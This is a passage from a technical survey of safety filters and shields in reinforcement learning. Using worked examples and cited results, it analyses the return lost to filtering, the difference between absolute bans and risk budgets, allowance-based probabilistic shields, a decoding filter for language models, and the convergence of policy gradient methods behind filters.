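The filter still blocks some safe actions. In a check on the cart task, the region that the filter treated as reliable was considerably smaller than the region where the model was accurate. The filter's flat boundary can also exclude safe actions. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or right but not go straight, the safe steering commands lie at both ends of the range, and a single boundary can keep only one end. If it keeps the end for the longer route, the agent must take that route.

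The failure counts also leave out any failures in the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. That data consisted of 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4 million for the walker.

### Bounds on the lost return

A guarantee on lost return would save engineers from having to measure it. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, offer one for a filter that handles policies with several possible manoeuvres, such as driving to any of four parking spaces. The filter looks for the collision-free trajectory with the highest probability under the policy. If J is the expected return, their bound is

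J(filtered) ≥ J(nominal) − √2 · γM√δ / (1 − γ)²

The nominal policy is the policy without the filter. M is the largest amount by which any action can be better or worse than the nominal policy's average in the same state. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the filtered policy from the nominal one must be at most δ in every state. This divergence is large when the filtered policy often takes actions that are improbable under the nominal one.

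With γ = 0.99, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative. It rules out a loss of the full 100 only if δ is below about 0.00005.

Much of the excess is avoidable. The difference between the two returns equals the expected discounted sum of the nominal policy's advantages along the filtered policy's path. Those advantages average zero under the nominal policy, so each term is at most 2M times the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. The loss is therefore at most

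2M · TV / (1 − γ)

where TV is the largest such distance in any state. A KL divergence of 0.01 implies a TV of at most 0.071, which gives a bound of about 14 instead of 1,400.

The assumption of a finite divergence is a more serious problem. For example, a nominal policy might draw its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a projection filter might turn every action above 1 into 1. The filtered policy then takes the action 1 with probability 0.159. The nominal policy takes exactly that action with probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite, however rarely the filter changes an action.

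Jun and Joa's own filter has this problem in every state, since it returns a single trajectory. They model its output as a normal distribution whose variance shrinks to zero, which makes the divergence in their formula grow without limit. This doesn't affect which trajectory the filter picks, because the growing term is the same for every trajectory, but the bound depends on the divergence itself.

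The assumption can hold for a finite set of actions, or for a filter that redraws from the same policy until it gets a safe action. If a redrawing filter rejects 1% of proposals, the KL divergence is almost exactly 0.01 and the TV is 0.01, so the direct bound gives a loss of at most 2. For projection filters, the TV is at most the probability that the filter changes the action. Engineers can estimate this probability from logs.

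Even the tighter bound covers only the loss from filtering a given policy, not the difference between the two optima. Suppose the nominal policy in the gap example always takes the detour. A filter that blocks the gap never has to intervene, so both divergences are zero and the bound correctly gives no loss. Yet the best return behind this filter is 0.279 lower than that of the best safe policy. Conversely, the cart's policy of constant acceleration has a return of 90 without a filter and 7.14 behind the projection filter, even though this filter does not lower the best safe return.

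Jun and Joa's parking experiments have the same limitation. They report a nominal return of 528 and filtered returns between 186 and 382, but they measured the nominal return with the obstacles removed. The difference therefore includes whatever return any safe driver would lose because of the obstacles.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do compare with the best safe policy. They prove, under some technical conditions, that their shield loses at most 2Z/(1 − γ) times the smallest value, over all numbers of steps T, of

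e + γᵀ + (Tη + b) / (κ + Tη + b)

Here Z is the largest absolute reward, e comes from computing the risk inexactly, η is the largest error in the learned transition probabilities, and b is the resulting error in the estimated risk. The slack κ is the amount by which some policy can stay below the permitted risk even in the worst case. The term γᵀ appears because the proof uses an agent that follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to this extra-safe policy.

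With Z = 1 and γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. If e = 0, κ = 0.05, η = 0.00001 and b = 0.0005, the loss is at most about 20. The bound is therefore informative, but only with a very accurate model. It is uninformative for an absolute ban, because no policy can have a risk below zero, so κ is zero, the fraction equals 1 and the permitted loss covers the whole range of returns.

### Measuring what a filter costs

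The return lost to a filter on a given task is the constrained optimum minus the filtered optimum, from the same starting states. For a small system, an engineer can compute both by solving the Bellman equation twice, once over the safe actions and once over the filter's outputs. For larger systems, both have to be estimated by training, and the learner may not reach either optimum.

The cart-like problem of Zhang and colleagues shows how to separate the loss caused by the filter from the loss caused by the learning algorithm. The agent behind an exact filter nearly matched the analytical optimum, so the learning algorithm caused almost no loss. With the same algorithm, the loss was 22 behind the filter that ignored the acceleration limit, and nearly all of that must be due to the filter. The loss was 1.27 behind the learned filter. Most robots have no exact filter to compare with, but an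 engineer can train the same algorithm behind the most permissive filter known to be safe and use that as the comparison.

An unfiltered agent is a suitable baseline only if it obeys the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that shields can degrade performance, and gives the example of an agent that has to reach a goal without running out of fuel. In very short episodes, the unshielded agent did better because it risked running out. That comparison attributes to the shield a loss in performance that comes from the constraint.

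Counting interventions doesn't measure how much safe behaviour a filter allows either, because an agent that has learned to take the detour never triggers the filter. On a simple obstacle task, Banerjee and colleagues recorded no interventions by the ordinary backup filter, yet the agents behind it averaged a return of 8.6, varying very widely between runs. Agents behind the planning filter, which accepts the same proposals, averaged 32.7, and an unfiltered agent that also had no violations averaged 32.9. So the rule for accepting proposals allowed a return close to the unfiltered agent's, and the low average behind the ordinary filter came from the agents' learning.

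An engineer can also check the filter without further training by running the best safe policy found for the task, by any method, through it. If the filter leaves every action unchanged, the filtered optimum is at least as high as that policy's return. If the filter changes some actions, the engineer knows which states to check for a blocked gap, though the agent may still have an equally good way around it.

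## Absolute bans compared with a budget of risk

Oh and colleagues' theorem is for designers who accept no risk of failure, but many accept a little. Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi with a 0.5% limit on the probability of a collision. Others have to accept some risk because every action carries it. If a drone's motors fail at random once in a million steps, no policy can guarantee that it stays in the air forever, so the maximal safe set is empty.

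### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action, a separate discount factor γ_c for costs, and a budget d. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ_c · c(s₁, a₁) + γ_c² · c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ d

The cost might count the seconds a car spends above the speed limit. To limit the probability of failure instead, we can set the cost to 1 in the step where the system first fails and 0 in every other step, with γ_c = 1. The total cost of a run is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure. A budget of zero then gives the absolute ban.

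### Two forks

Suppose a robot comes to two forks, one after the other. At each fork it can take a safe route, which earns nothing, or a shortcut, which ends in failure with probability 0.1. Entering the shortcut earns a reward of 1 at the first fork and 3 at the second, even if the robot then fails. A failure ends the run. There is no discounting, and the designers accept a total failure probability of 0.1.

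| Shortcuts the robot takes | Return | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second only | 3 | 0.1 |
| Both | 3.7 | 0.19 |

The constrained optimum is 3, and the robot reaches it by taking only the second shortcut. Choosing at random can't improve on this. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that the robot enters the first and second shortcut. Its return is P₁ + 3P₂ and its failure probability is 0.1(P₁ + P₂), so

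return = 30 · (failure probability) − 2P₁

Within the budget this is at most 3, and it equals 3 only if P₁ = 0.

A filter that applies the same risk threshold at both forks can't produce this result. With a threshold below 0.1, it blocks both shortcuts, as a perfect filter for the absolute ban would, and the filtered optimum is 0. With a threshold of 0.1 or more, it allows both, so an agent that maximises return takes both and fails with probability 0.19, nearly twice the budget.

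An engineer could build a filter that blocks only the first shortcut, but would have to know the rewards. If the rewards were swapped, the same filter would limit the robot to a return of 1 when 3 was possible. A perfect filter for an absolute ban works whatever the rewards are.

With a risk budget of 0.05, the best policy enters the second shortcut half the time and earns 1.5. A list of allowed actions can't enforce that limit, even if the rewards are known, because it either rules the shortcut out or lets the robot take it every time.

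### Why the equality proof doesn't carry over

Under the absolute ban, each state has its own fixed set of safe actions, whatever the policy does elsewhere. With a budget, the choices depend on each other. The second shortcut is acceptable only if the robot skipped the first, so the second fork has no fixed set of allowed actions over which the Bellman operator could take its maximum.

The Bellman equation also relies on a principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan has reached. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that this principle may fail in constrained problems, and credits the counterexample to Haviv.

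Suppose a coin toss decides the robot's route. Heads takes it to a fork with a shortcut that earns 5 and fails with probability 0.2, while tails takes it straight home. If the robot always uses the shortcut when it reaches the fork, its overall failure probability is 0.1, which is within the budget. But once the robot is at the fork, its failure probability is 0.2, so a planner that applied the limit again there would reject the plan.

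Some people would object to budgets because the robot that tosses heads runs twice the stated risk. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) say that limits on expected cost are often inappropriate in highly safety-critical settings, because such limits hold only on average.

A common alternative is to penalize the agent for risk. With a penalty of 20 per unit of failure probability, each shortcut incurs a penalty of 2. This outweighs the benefit of the first shortcut but not the second, so the robot takes only the second, which is optimal. Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training, but *ProSh* notes that they can't guarantee safety at any particular time. The penalty may also fail to determine the policy. With a risk budget of 0.05, the robot should take the shortcut at the second fork half the time, but the correct penalty of 30 per unit only makes it indifferent between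 taking the shortcut and not.

### Thresholds in each state

The probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues use a threshold in each state. For every action a, they compute val(a), the failure probability if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest val of any action in that state

With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain; with δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions with up to twice the smallest possible risk; and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. Because the threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one action left, even where every action is dangerous. At the two forks, the safe route has no risk, so any δ above 0 blocks both shortcuts.

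Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that val(a) assumes the safest behaviour later, and that a series of bad choices may still lead to failure with high probability. Because shielding can lead to suboptimal policies, they suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. This wouldn't help at the forks, because the only setting of δ that allows the second shortcut also allows the first.

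In one experiment with the game Pac-Man, the shield looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without. With three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without, because looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough to keep it from being surrounded. The agent lost 500 points when it was caught, so avoiding ghosts usually also increased its return. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much a shield reduces return when safety and return conflict.

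Goodall and Belardinelli give each step t its own threshold ε_t and require the thresholds to sum to at most the total budget ε. The shield allows a proposed action only if the probability of failure after taking it and then following a backup policy is below ε_t. They prove that the total risk stays within ε, provided the shield evaluates these probabilities correctly.

For an episode of T steps, each threshold can be an equal share of the budget, ε/T. At the forks that is 0.05, so the shield blocks both shortcuts and the return is 0. The shares shrink as episodes get longer, and a budget of 0.01 over 1,000 steps leaves 0.00001 for each step. Unequal shares could leave more for the steps where risk raises the return most, but the engineer would have to know in advance which steps those are.

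### A threshold filter for language models

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Let V be the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the original model writes the rest. The filter removes every token that would take V below a threshold c, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original among all distributions that avoid the removed tokens, which makes it the counterpart of a projection.

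Einbinder and colleagues assume that V is exact and that at least one token always passes the filter. They prove that the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt, and that from every point it reaches, it finishes safely with probability at least c. This per-state threshold limits the total risk because V already includes the risks that the original model would take later, and removing the least safe tokens cannot lower the probability of a safe answer.

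They also limit needless interventions. If the original model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the filter interferes with at most this fraction of its safe answers:

c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

For p = 0.9, the limit is 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8.

None of these results concerns how useful the answers are, and the forks show what can go wrong. Suppose the original policy takes both shortcuts and c = 0.9. The probability of finishing safely is 0.81 if the robot enters the first shortcut and 0.9 if it doesn't, so the filter blocks the first and then allows the second. The return is 3, which happens to be the constrained optimum. If the two shortcuts' rewards were swapped, the filter would still block the first shortcut and the return would be 1.

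The safety floor also depends on keeping the original policy. If that policy never took the second shortcut, each shortcut would have a V of 0.9 and the filter would allow both. An agent retrained behind this filter could then take both and fail with probability 0.19.

In the experiments, a small neural network estimated V. The share of harmless answers rose from 84% to 93.5% on one set of prompts, from 76% to 93.5% on a second, and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. The method balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as earlier decoding methods, and sometimes better. However, the same language model labelled the training data and judged the answers, so some of the gain may reflect that model's errors. Einbinder and colleagues can calibrate c on held-out safe answers. This keeps the limit on needless interventions despite errors in V, but it doesn't restore the safety floor.

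### Adding the remaining risk to the state

The second fork has no fixed set of allowed actions because the state leaves out how much risk the robot has already used. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds this information by replacing each state s with a pair (s, q), where q is the largest failure probability permitted from that point on. At the start, q equals the whole budget.

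Let β(s) be the smallest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s. In each state the agent chooses a probability x_a for every action a, and also an allowance α(s′) for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Σ_a x_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q

The first condition rules out allowances that no policy could meet. In particular, a failure state has β = 1, so its allowance must be 1. The second condition keeps the average of the new allowances at or below the current allowance.

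At the first fork, q = 0.1. If the robot takes the shortcut, the failure state contributes 0.1 × 1 to the average, which uses up the whole allowance. The robot then reaches the second fork with an allowance of 0, so the shield blocks the shortcut there. If it takes the safe route at the first fork, it can keep the full 0.1 and use it on the second shortcut. The robot can learn from the rewards to prefer the second shortcut, which earns 3, to the first, which earns 1. If the rewards were swapped, the same shield would let it learn to take the first shortcut.

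The shield also handles the harder cases. With a budget of 0.05, it lets the robot take the second shortcut with probability ½. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign an allowance of 0.2 to heads and 0 to tails, which averages 0.1.

The safety proof uses induction on n to show that the probability of failing within n steps from (s, q) is at most q. For n = 0, this probability is 0 except in failure states, where the allowance is 1. If the claim holds for n steps, the probability of failing within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the allowances α(s′), which the second condition keeps at or below q.

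If β is exact, the best policy behind the shield is also the best of all policies within the budget, including those that depend on history. For any policy within the budget, each allowance can be set to that policy's actual failure probability from the next state. Both conditions then hold, so the shield allows the policy. Conversely, the safety proof shows that every policy behind the shield stays within the budget. The proof for perfect filters has the same two parts, and the argument works here because a filter can now check the constraint one state at a time.

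The theorem requires a finite MDP with known probabilities for all transitions that matter to safety, and a budget of at least β at the starting state. In practice, an algorithm computes an upper bound on β. The return approaches the constrained optimum as the bound tightens, provided some policy has a failure probability strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The forks meet this condition because the robot can avoid all risk.

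Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the same construction to build a robust shield from confidence intervals, except that the second condition must hold for the worst probabilities inside the intervals. They prove that this shield allows every policy that is safe in this worst case, and no others.

### Tests with exact risks

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall trained PPO behind their shield on six tasks:

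| Task | States | Failure budget | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 200,000 each |
| Pacman | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The shielded agents stayed within the budget on every task. On the grid and bridge tasks, their return reached or nearly reached 1, the full reward for reaching a target, so they came close to the constrained optimum. On the bridge tasks, they learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent, which immediately learned to head straight for the goal despite the lava. The added allowances also enlarge the state and action spaces, which may slow learning further.

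Media streaming is a better test of whether training finds the best safe policy, because safety and reward conflict there. The agent loses a point whenever its buffer is empty, but must almost never use the fast filling rate more than 20 times in 40 steps. The return improved during training and stayed below zero. The paper doesn't compare this return with the exact constrained optimum, although linear programming could compute the optimum for such a small system.

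On every task, the shielded agent clearly outperformed CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that learns how heavily to penalize risk. With a much looser budget of 0.5, CPO found the optimal policy on two tasks, but far more slowly than the shielded agent. Its poor returns under the strict budgets may therefore come from slow learning.

A positive budget allows failures during training. With a budget of 0.01, 500 Pacman episodes could include five failures on average without breaking the guarantee.

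### ProSh and learned risk

*ProSh* uses the same idea when the transition probabilities are unknown. It limits expected discounted cost, and a learned critic estimates the smallest expected cost that can follow each action. The agent proposes a probability distribution over actions and an allowance for each action. The shield raises any allowance that is below the critic's estimate. If the average allowance is then above the overall allowance, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average back within the overall allowance.

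If an agent at the second fork has an allowance of 0.05 and proposes the shortcut every time, a shield with an accurate critic would reduce this to half the time. The paper gives a similar example with a cost limit of 0.5, where the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and earns 0.5. Neither a filter that bans the costly action nor a method that holds every run to the limit can match this.

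The paper proves optimality only for deterministic environments. The coin toss shows how chance can make the policy suboptimal. In *ProSh* the agent sets an allowance for each action, but a fixed rule based on the critic divides it among the next states. The smallest possible cost is zero after both heads and tails, so each gets an allowance of 0.1. After heads, the robot can then take the shortcut only half the time, and its return is 1.25 instead of 2.5. The paper suggests, as future work, learning where risk is most worthwhile.

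The cost guarantee also depends on the critic's largest error, Δ. With γ_c = 0.99, the method can exceed the budget by up to 0.102 if Δ is 0.001, and by up to 1.02 if Δ is 0.01. These figures use the bound in the paper's summary of its results, where the last term is Δ/(1 − γ_c). That term is twice as large in the paper's safety theorem, which raises the possible excess for Δ = 0.01 to 2.02.

Whether an excess of 1.02 matters depends on the budget d. If d is 10, the excess is about a tenth of the budget. If d is a failure probability of 0.1, the bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

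The experiments covered six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs per method on each task. The cost limit was 10 on the two running tasks and the two Circle tasks, and 5 on the two Goal tasks. *ProSh* stayed within the limit throughout training on the running tasks, and after a short initial period on the Circle tasks. On the Goal tasks its average cost was within the limit, but its cost varied so much between runs that the paper doesn't describe it as fully safe. It also had a lower return there than CPO, which broke the limit.

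*ProSh* doesn't always reach the constrained optimum. One method it was compared with, PPO-Saute, adds the remaining cost budget to the state and changes the reward when the budget runs out. In one of the running tasks, which uses a one-legged hopping robot, both methods stayed within the limit but PPO-Saute earned a higher return, so a better safe policy existed than the one *ProSh* learned.

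## Whether policy gradient methods reach the filtered optimum

The best policy behind a perfect filter has the same return as the best safe policy, but an algorithm still has to find it. Many practical algorithms are policy gradient methods. They describe the policy by a list of parameters θ, estimate how the return J(θ) changes with each parameter, and move θ a small step in the direction that raises the return fastest.

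Some theorems about policy gradient methods show only that the estimated gradient is correct on average. Others show that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but that point may be a poor local optimum or lie on a flat stretch. Only a few guarantee convergence to the global optimum.

### Finite problems with a full table of parameters

Convergence theorems for ordinary MDPs also apply to the filtered MDP if it meets their conditions. For tabular Q-learning, which stores one value for each state and action, the agent must keep trying every proposal in every state, and its step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The cart has 35 safe states and three proposals, so the table has 105 entries. At x = 4, v = 3, all three proposals make the cart brake, but the agent still has to learn their values separately.

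The simplest policy gradient method with a comparable guarantee uses a softmax policy, which has one parameter for each state and action:

π(a | s) = exp(θ_{s,a}) / Σ_b exp(θ_{s,b})

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) shows that, with exact gradients and a constant step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, the policy's value converges to the optimal value in every state. The step-size limit, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1, is 0.000125 for γ = 0.9, with or without a filter.

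The theorem also requires episodes to start in every state with positive probability. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) explains why such a condition is necessary. A policy that never visits a rewarding state has a gradient of zero, however bad the policy is. Behind a filter, the starting states only have to cover the maximal safe set. An engineer can safely start the cart at x = 4, v = 3, because the filter will brake. No policy can save the cart from x = 7, v = 3, so that state isn't part of the filtered MDP.

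So for a small problem with a perfect filter, softmax policy gradient does reach the constrained optimum. The theorem doesn't say how soon.

### How long convergence can take

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. However, the constant in front depends on the problem and on the initial policy, and it can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct MDPs where the number of updates is at least about

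(1/η) · |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

for step size η and some constant c > 0. This holds even with exact gradients and a favourable start. An ordinary MDP is also a filtered MDP whose filter never has to act, so the filtered case has the same worst case.

The gradient can also be tiny when the policy is far from optimal. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* describes a chain of H + 2 states where only one of four actions leads towards the single reward. If H = 600 and the policy picks that action with probability below ¼ in every state, the paper's bounds put the size of the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹ and the policy's value at least 75 below the optimum. The parameters in this example are the action probabilities themselves. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is nearly zero would stop at such a policy.

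One remedy is to add a term to the objective that keeps every action's probability away from zero. The number of updates then grows only in proportion to

|S|²|A|² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

times a factor for how well the starting states cover the optimal policy's path. For the cart with ε = 0.1, this expression is already about 10¹², so a polynomial bound doesn't promise a quick run either.

### When the policy can't represent everything

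A neural network has far fewer parameters than a robot has states and actions, so in general one can hope at most for the best policy the network can represent, and gradient ascent may not find even that.

*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives small examples with one state and four actions, worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy has two parameters and two numbers describe each action, so we can draw the actions as the corners of a four-sided figure. In one example, the rewards around the figure are 9, 8, 7, 6. Softmax policy gradient starts near the corner worth 6 and climbs between neighbouring corners until it reaches 9, which takes millions of updates. In another example, 8 and 7 swap places, so the corner worth 8 lies between 7 and 6, and the same algorithm climbs to 8 and stays there.

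A filter can create such a trap. Suppose the order is again 9, 8, 7, 6, but the action worth 8 is unsafe and the filter replaces it with the action worth 6. The proposals are now worth 9, 6, 7, 6. From the same starting point, the policy climbs to 7 and gets stuck, because both neighbours are worth 6. The filtered optimum is still 9, because the best action is safe, but the policy would have to pass through the unsafe action to reach it. If the filter substituted the action worth 9 instead, the policy could reach 9 again. A perfect filter's choice of substitute can therefore affect whether the algorithm reaches the optimum, even though it doesn't change the optimum itself.

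### Correcting the gradient for a projection

Some policies are deterministic: they output a single action u = π(s) and learn from the slope of a value function with respect to that action. If the value function describes executed actions, the calculation has to include the effect of the projection. Gros and colleagues derive the correct gradient:

∇J = E[∇π(s) · M(s) · ∇A(s, u)]

Here ∇π is the slope of the proposed action with respect to the parameters, and A is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The slope of A is taken at the executed action u. The matrix M describes how the executed action moves when the proposal moves. If the filter leaves the proposal unchanged, M is the identity. If the projection puts the action on a flat boundary, M keeps the part of any movement along the boundary and removes the part perpendicular to it.

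Leaving out M can reverse the direction of learning. The two-motor vehicle from earlier has cost ½(u₁ − 2)² + ½(u₁ + u₂ − 2)², and its first thrust must not exceed 1. If the policy always requests a total thrust of 2 and learns only how to split it, it proposes (2 + θ, −θ). At θ = 0 the filter executes (1, 0), which has a cost of 1. The gradient of the cost there is (−2, −1).

With M, only the second component contributes to the derivative of the cost with respect to θ, which is +1. The algorithm lowers θ until it reaches −1, where the policy proposes the best safe action, (1, 1), at a cost of ½. Without M, the algorithm calculates the derivative as −2 + 1 = −1, so it raises θ, which moves more thrust to the motor already at its limit. This derivative stays at −1, so θ keeps growing. At θ = 1 the cost has risen to 2.5.

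Random policies need a different treatment. A projection sends whole regions of proposals to single points on the boundary, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues show that the learner can use the density of the original proposal u_p and the advantage of the executed action u:

∇J = E[∇ log π(u_p | s) · A(s, u)]

Their proof of the formula replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation and then lets the approximation become exact. The formula also follows from treating the filter as part of the environment, because the advantage of a proposed action is then the advantage of the action the filter outputs. This second argument also works for fallback filters.

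Both formulas give the true gradient if the advantage is exact and the boundary meets some regularity conditions, but following that gradient doesn't guarantee a global optimum. Gros and colleagues say only that policy gradient methods find parameters that are "at least locally" optimal, and behind a projection these methods can fail to find even a local optimum.

### A correct gradient of zero

Suppose there is one state, the reward is −(u − 0.5)², and actions up to u = 1 are safe. The best action, u = 0.5, is safe and earns 0. A deterministic policy starts by proposing u = 2.

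The projection executes 1 instead of the proposed u = 2, and the reward is −0.25. Every other proposal above 1 has the same result, so the filtered reward is flat there. The true gradient is zero and the policy never moves, even though the filter allows the best action. This is the most harmful form of action aliasing. The gradient is zero whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or the policy, because an exact value function over proposals has no slope at u = 2 and M is zero in the corrected formula.

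The uncorrected gradient, which omits M, would work here. The slope of the reward at the executed action is −1, so the algorithm lowers u from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5. The gradient with M fails in this example and the one without M failed in the two-motor example, so neither is safe to use in general.

Random proposals can supply a slope, but how much depends on their spread. The following are exact gradients for normally distributed proposals with mean 2:

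| Standard deviation of the proposals | Share of proposals below 1 | Gradient with respect to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | −0.00003 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | −0.014 |
| 1 | 15.9% | +0.008 |

With the smallest spread, the policy moves toward the best action, but negligibly slowly. With the largest spread, it moves away from the best action because some proposals land so far below 0.5 that they earn less than −0.25, and the agent can avoid them by proposing actions that the filter will cut back to 1. If the algorithm also adjusted the spread, it could in principle overcome this problem by reducing the spread once its proposals were near the best action.

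### Shields that the learner can differentiate

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, build the shield into the policy. A small logic program computes the probability that each action is safe, for example from noisy readings of nearby obstacles. The shield then multiplies the policy's probabilities by these values and rescales them:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

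The denominator is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. Say a car's policy accelerates with probability 0.5, and accelerating is safe with probability 0.28 because there is probably an obstacle ahead. If all the other actions are certainly safe, the denominator is 0.64, and the shielded policy accelerates with probability 0.14/0.64, or about 22%.

Some shields reject unsafe actions and resample from the policy until an action passes. The executed actions then follow π⁺, but the usual update differentiates log π. Yang and colleagues argue that this mismatch can lead to a suboptimal policy even if the shield identifies safe actions perfectly.

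For example, suppose there are two safe actions with rewards −1 and −2 and one unsafe action, and the learner multiplies ∇ log π by the raw reward. Because the rewards are negative, every update makes the accepted action less likely, and the unsafe action gains probability until the policy proposes almost nothing else. The average change in a safe action's parameter is then π⁺(a) times its reward. The relative probabilities of the two safe actions settle where these products are equal, so the shielded policy takes the better action only two-thirds of the time. Its average reward is −1.33 when it could be −1.

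But the mismatch disappears if the learner uses the exact advantage instead of the raw reward. The two gradients differ by a term proportional to the average reward or advantage used to weight them, and the exact advantage averages zero under the shielded policy. Since most modern policy gradient methods estimate an advantage, the objection is weaker in practice. It also doesn't apply to a fixed filter in the environment, where the learner credits each result to the action it proposed.

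Yang and colleagues propose differentiating log π⁺ itself, with an extra term that makes the policy safer when safety is uncertain. They state that the method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect, citing the policy gradient theorem. That theorem gives a formula for the gradient but doesn't rule out local optima or flat regions, so it doesn't prove the claim for neural networks.

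The claim can be corrected for policies with a separate softmax parameter for each state-action pair. With perfect information, the shield removes the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which leaves an ordinary softmax policy over the safe actions. The global convergence theorem then applies if its conditions on coverage and step size hold.

The experiments covered two versions each of a star-collecting game, a Pacman game and a car-racing task, with five runs of 600,000 steps. With perfect sensors, the method had 50.2% fewer violations and 0.5% higher return than unshielded PPO, and 25.7% fewer violations and 4.8% higher return than a rejection-based shield. These results can't confirm the convergence claim, because the shields let violations through even with perfect sensors. In car racing, for instance, the sensors didn't account for the car's inertia, and the rejection-based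 shield led to 18% more violations than no shield.

### A bound with a remainder that doesn't vanish

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, update the shield during training so that it can become less restrictive. Their policy combines a neural network f with a simpler controller g that has a proof of safety. The system executes f's action if every possible next state lies in the region that the proof covers, and g's action otherwise. The algorithm improves f by gradient steps, fits a new provably safe g to the combined policy, and repeats.

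The gradient step treats the action as if it always came from f. This introduces a bias, which they bound in terms of ζ, the probability that the shield intervenes. After T rounds, the average cost of the controllers g exceeds that of the best such controller by at most the order of

σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

where σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, ε the error in fitting g, β the sampling bias, and L how fast the gradient can change. More training removes only the 1/T. Even with perfect fitting and no sampling bias, the term Lζ remains as long as the shield keeps intervening.

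The bound compares g with the best controller of the same simple form, so it doesn't directly bound how far g is from the constrained optimum. It also assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which would already rule out poor local optima. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives a small MDP where this kind of assumption fails, even if the policy can represent every choice of action probabilities. So Anderson and colleagues don't have an unbiased gradient, and they have no guarantee about where the algorithm ends up outside the convex case.

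The difficulties in both of these papers, as in that of Gros and colleagues, come from the update rule, although Oh and colleagues cite all three for the view that hard safety constraints limit performance.

### The same filter in the environment and in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues tested how much these differences matter for projection filters. They used two actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic).

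A2C has a stochastic policy and a critic that estimates only state values. It computes the advantage from rewards and these values, so the critic takes neither the proposed nor the executed action as input. The policy update uses the probability density of the originally proposed action, as in Gros and colleagues' formula. Markgraf and colleagues prove that every update is then the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy.

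The other algorithm was TD3, which has a deterministic policy and a critic that estimates the value of actions. With the filter in the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals, and an accurate critic is flat in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. With the filter in the policy, the critic learns only about safe actions, but the matrix M removes the gradient's component in that same direction. Markgraf and colleagues expected the second arrangement to be affected more, because M always removes that component, whereas an inaccurate critic may still have some slope in that direction, which could let the policy escape.

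They compared the two on balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot past obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They also tried penalizing the squared size of the correction. With the filter in the environment, they subtracted the penalty from the reward. With the filter in the policy, they either added the penalty directly to the policy's training loss or trained a second critic to predict future penalties. The table gives TD3's mean return over seven training runs, using the best of four penalty weights.

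| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with better of the two remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
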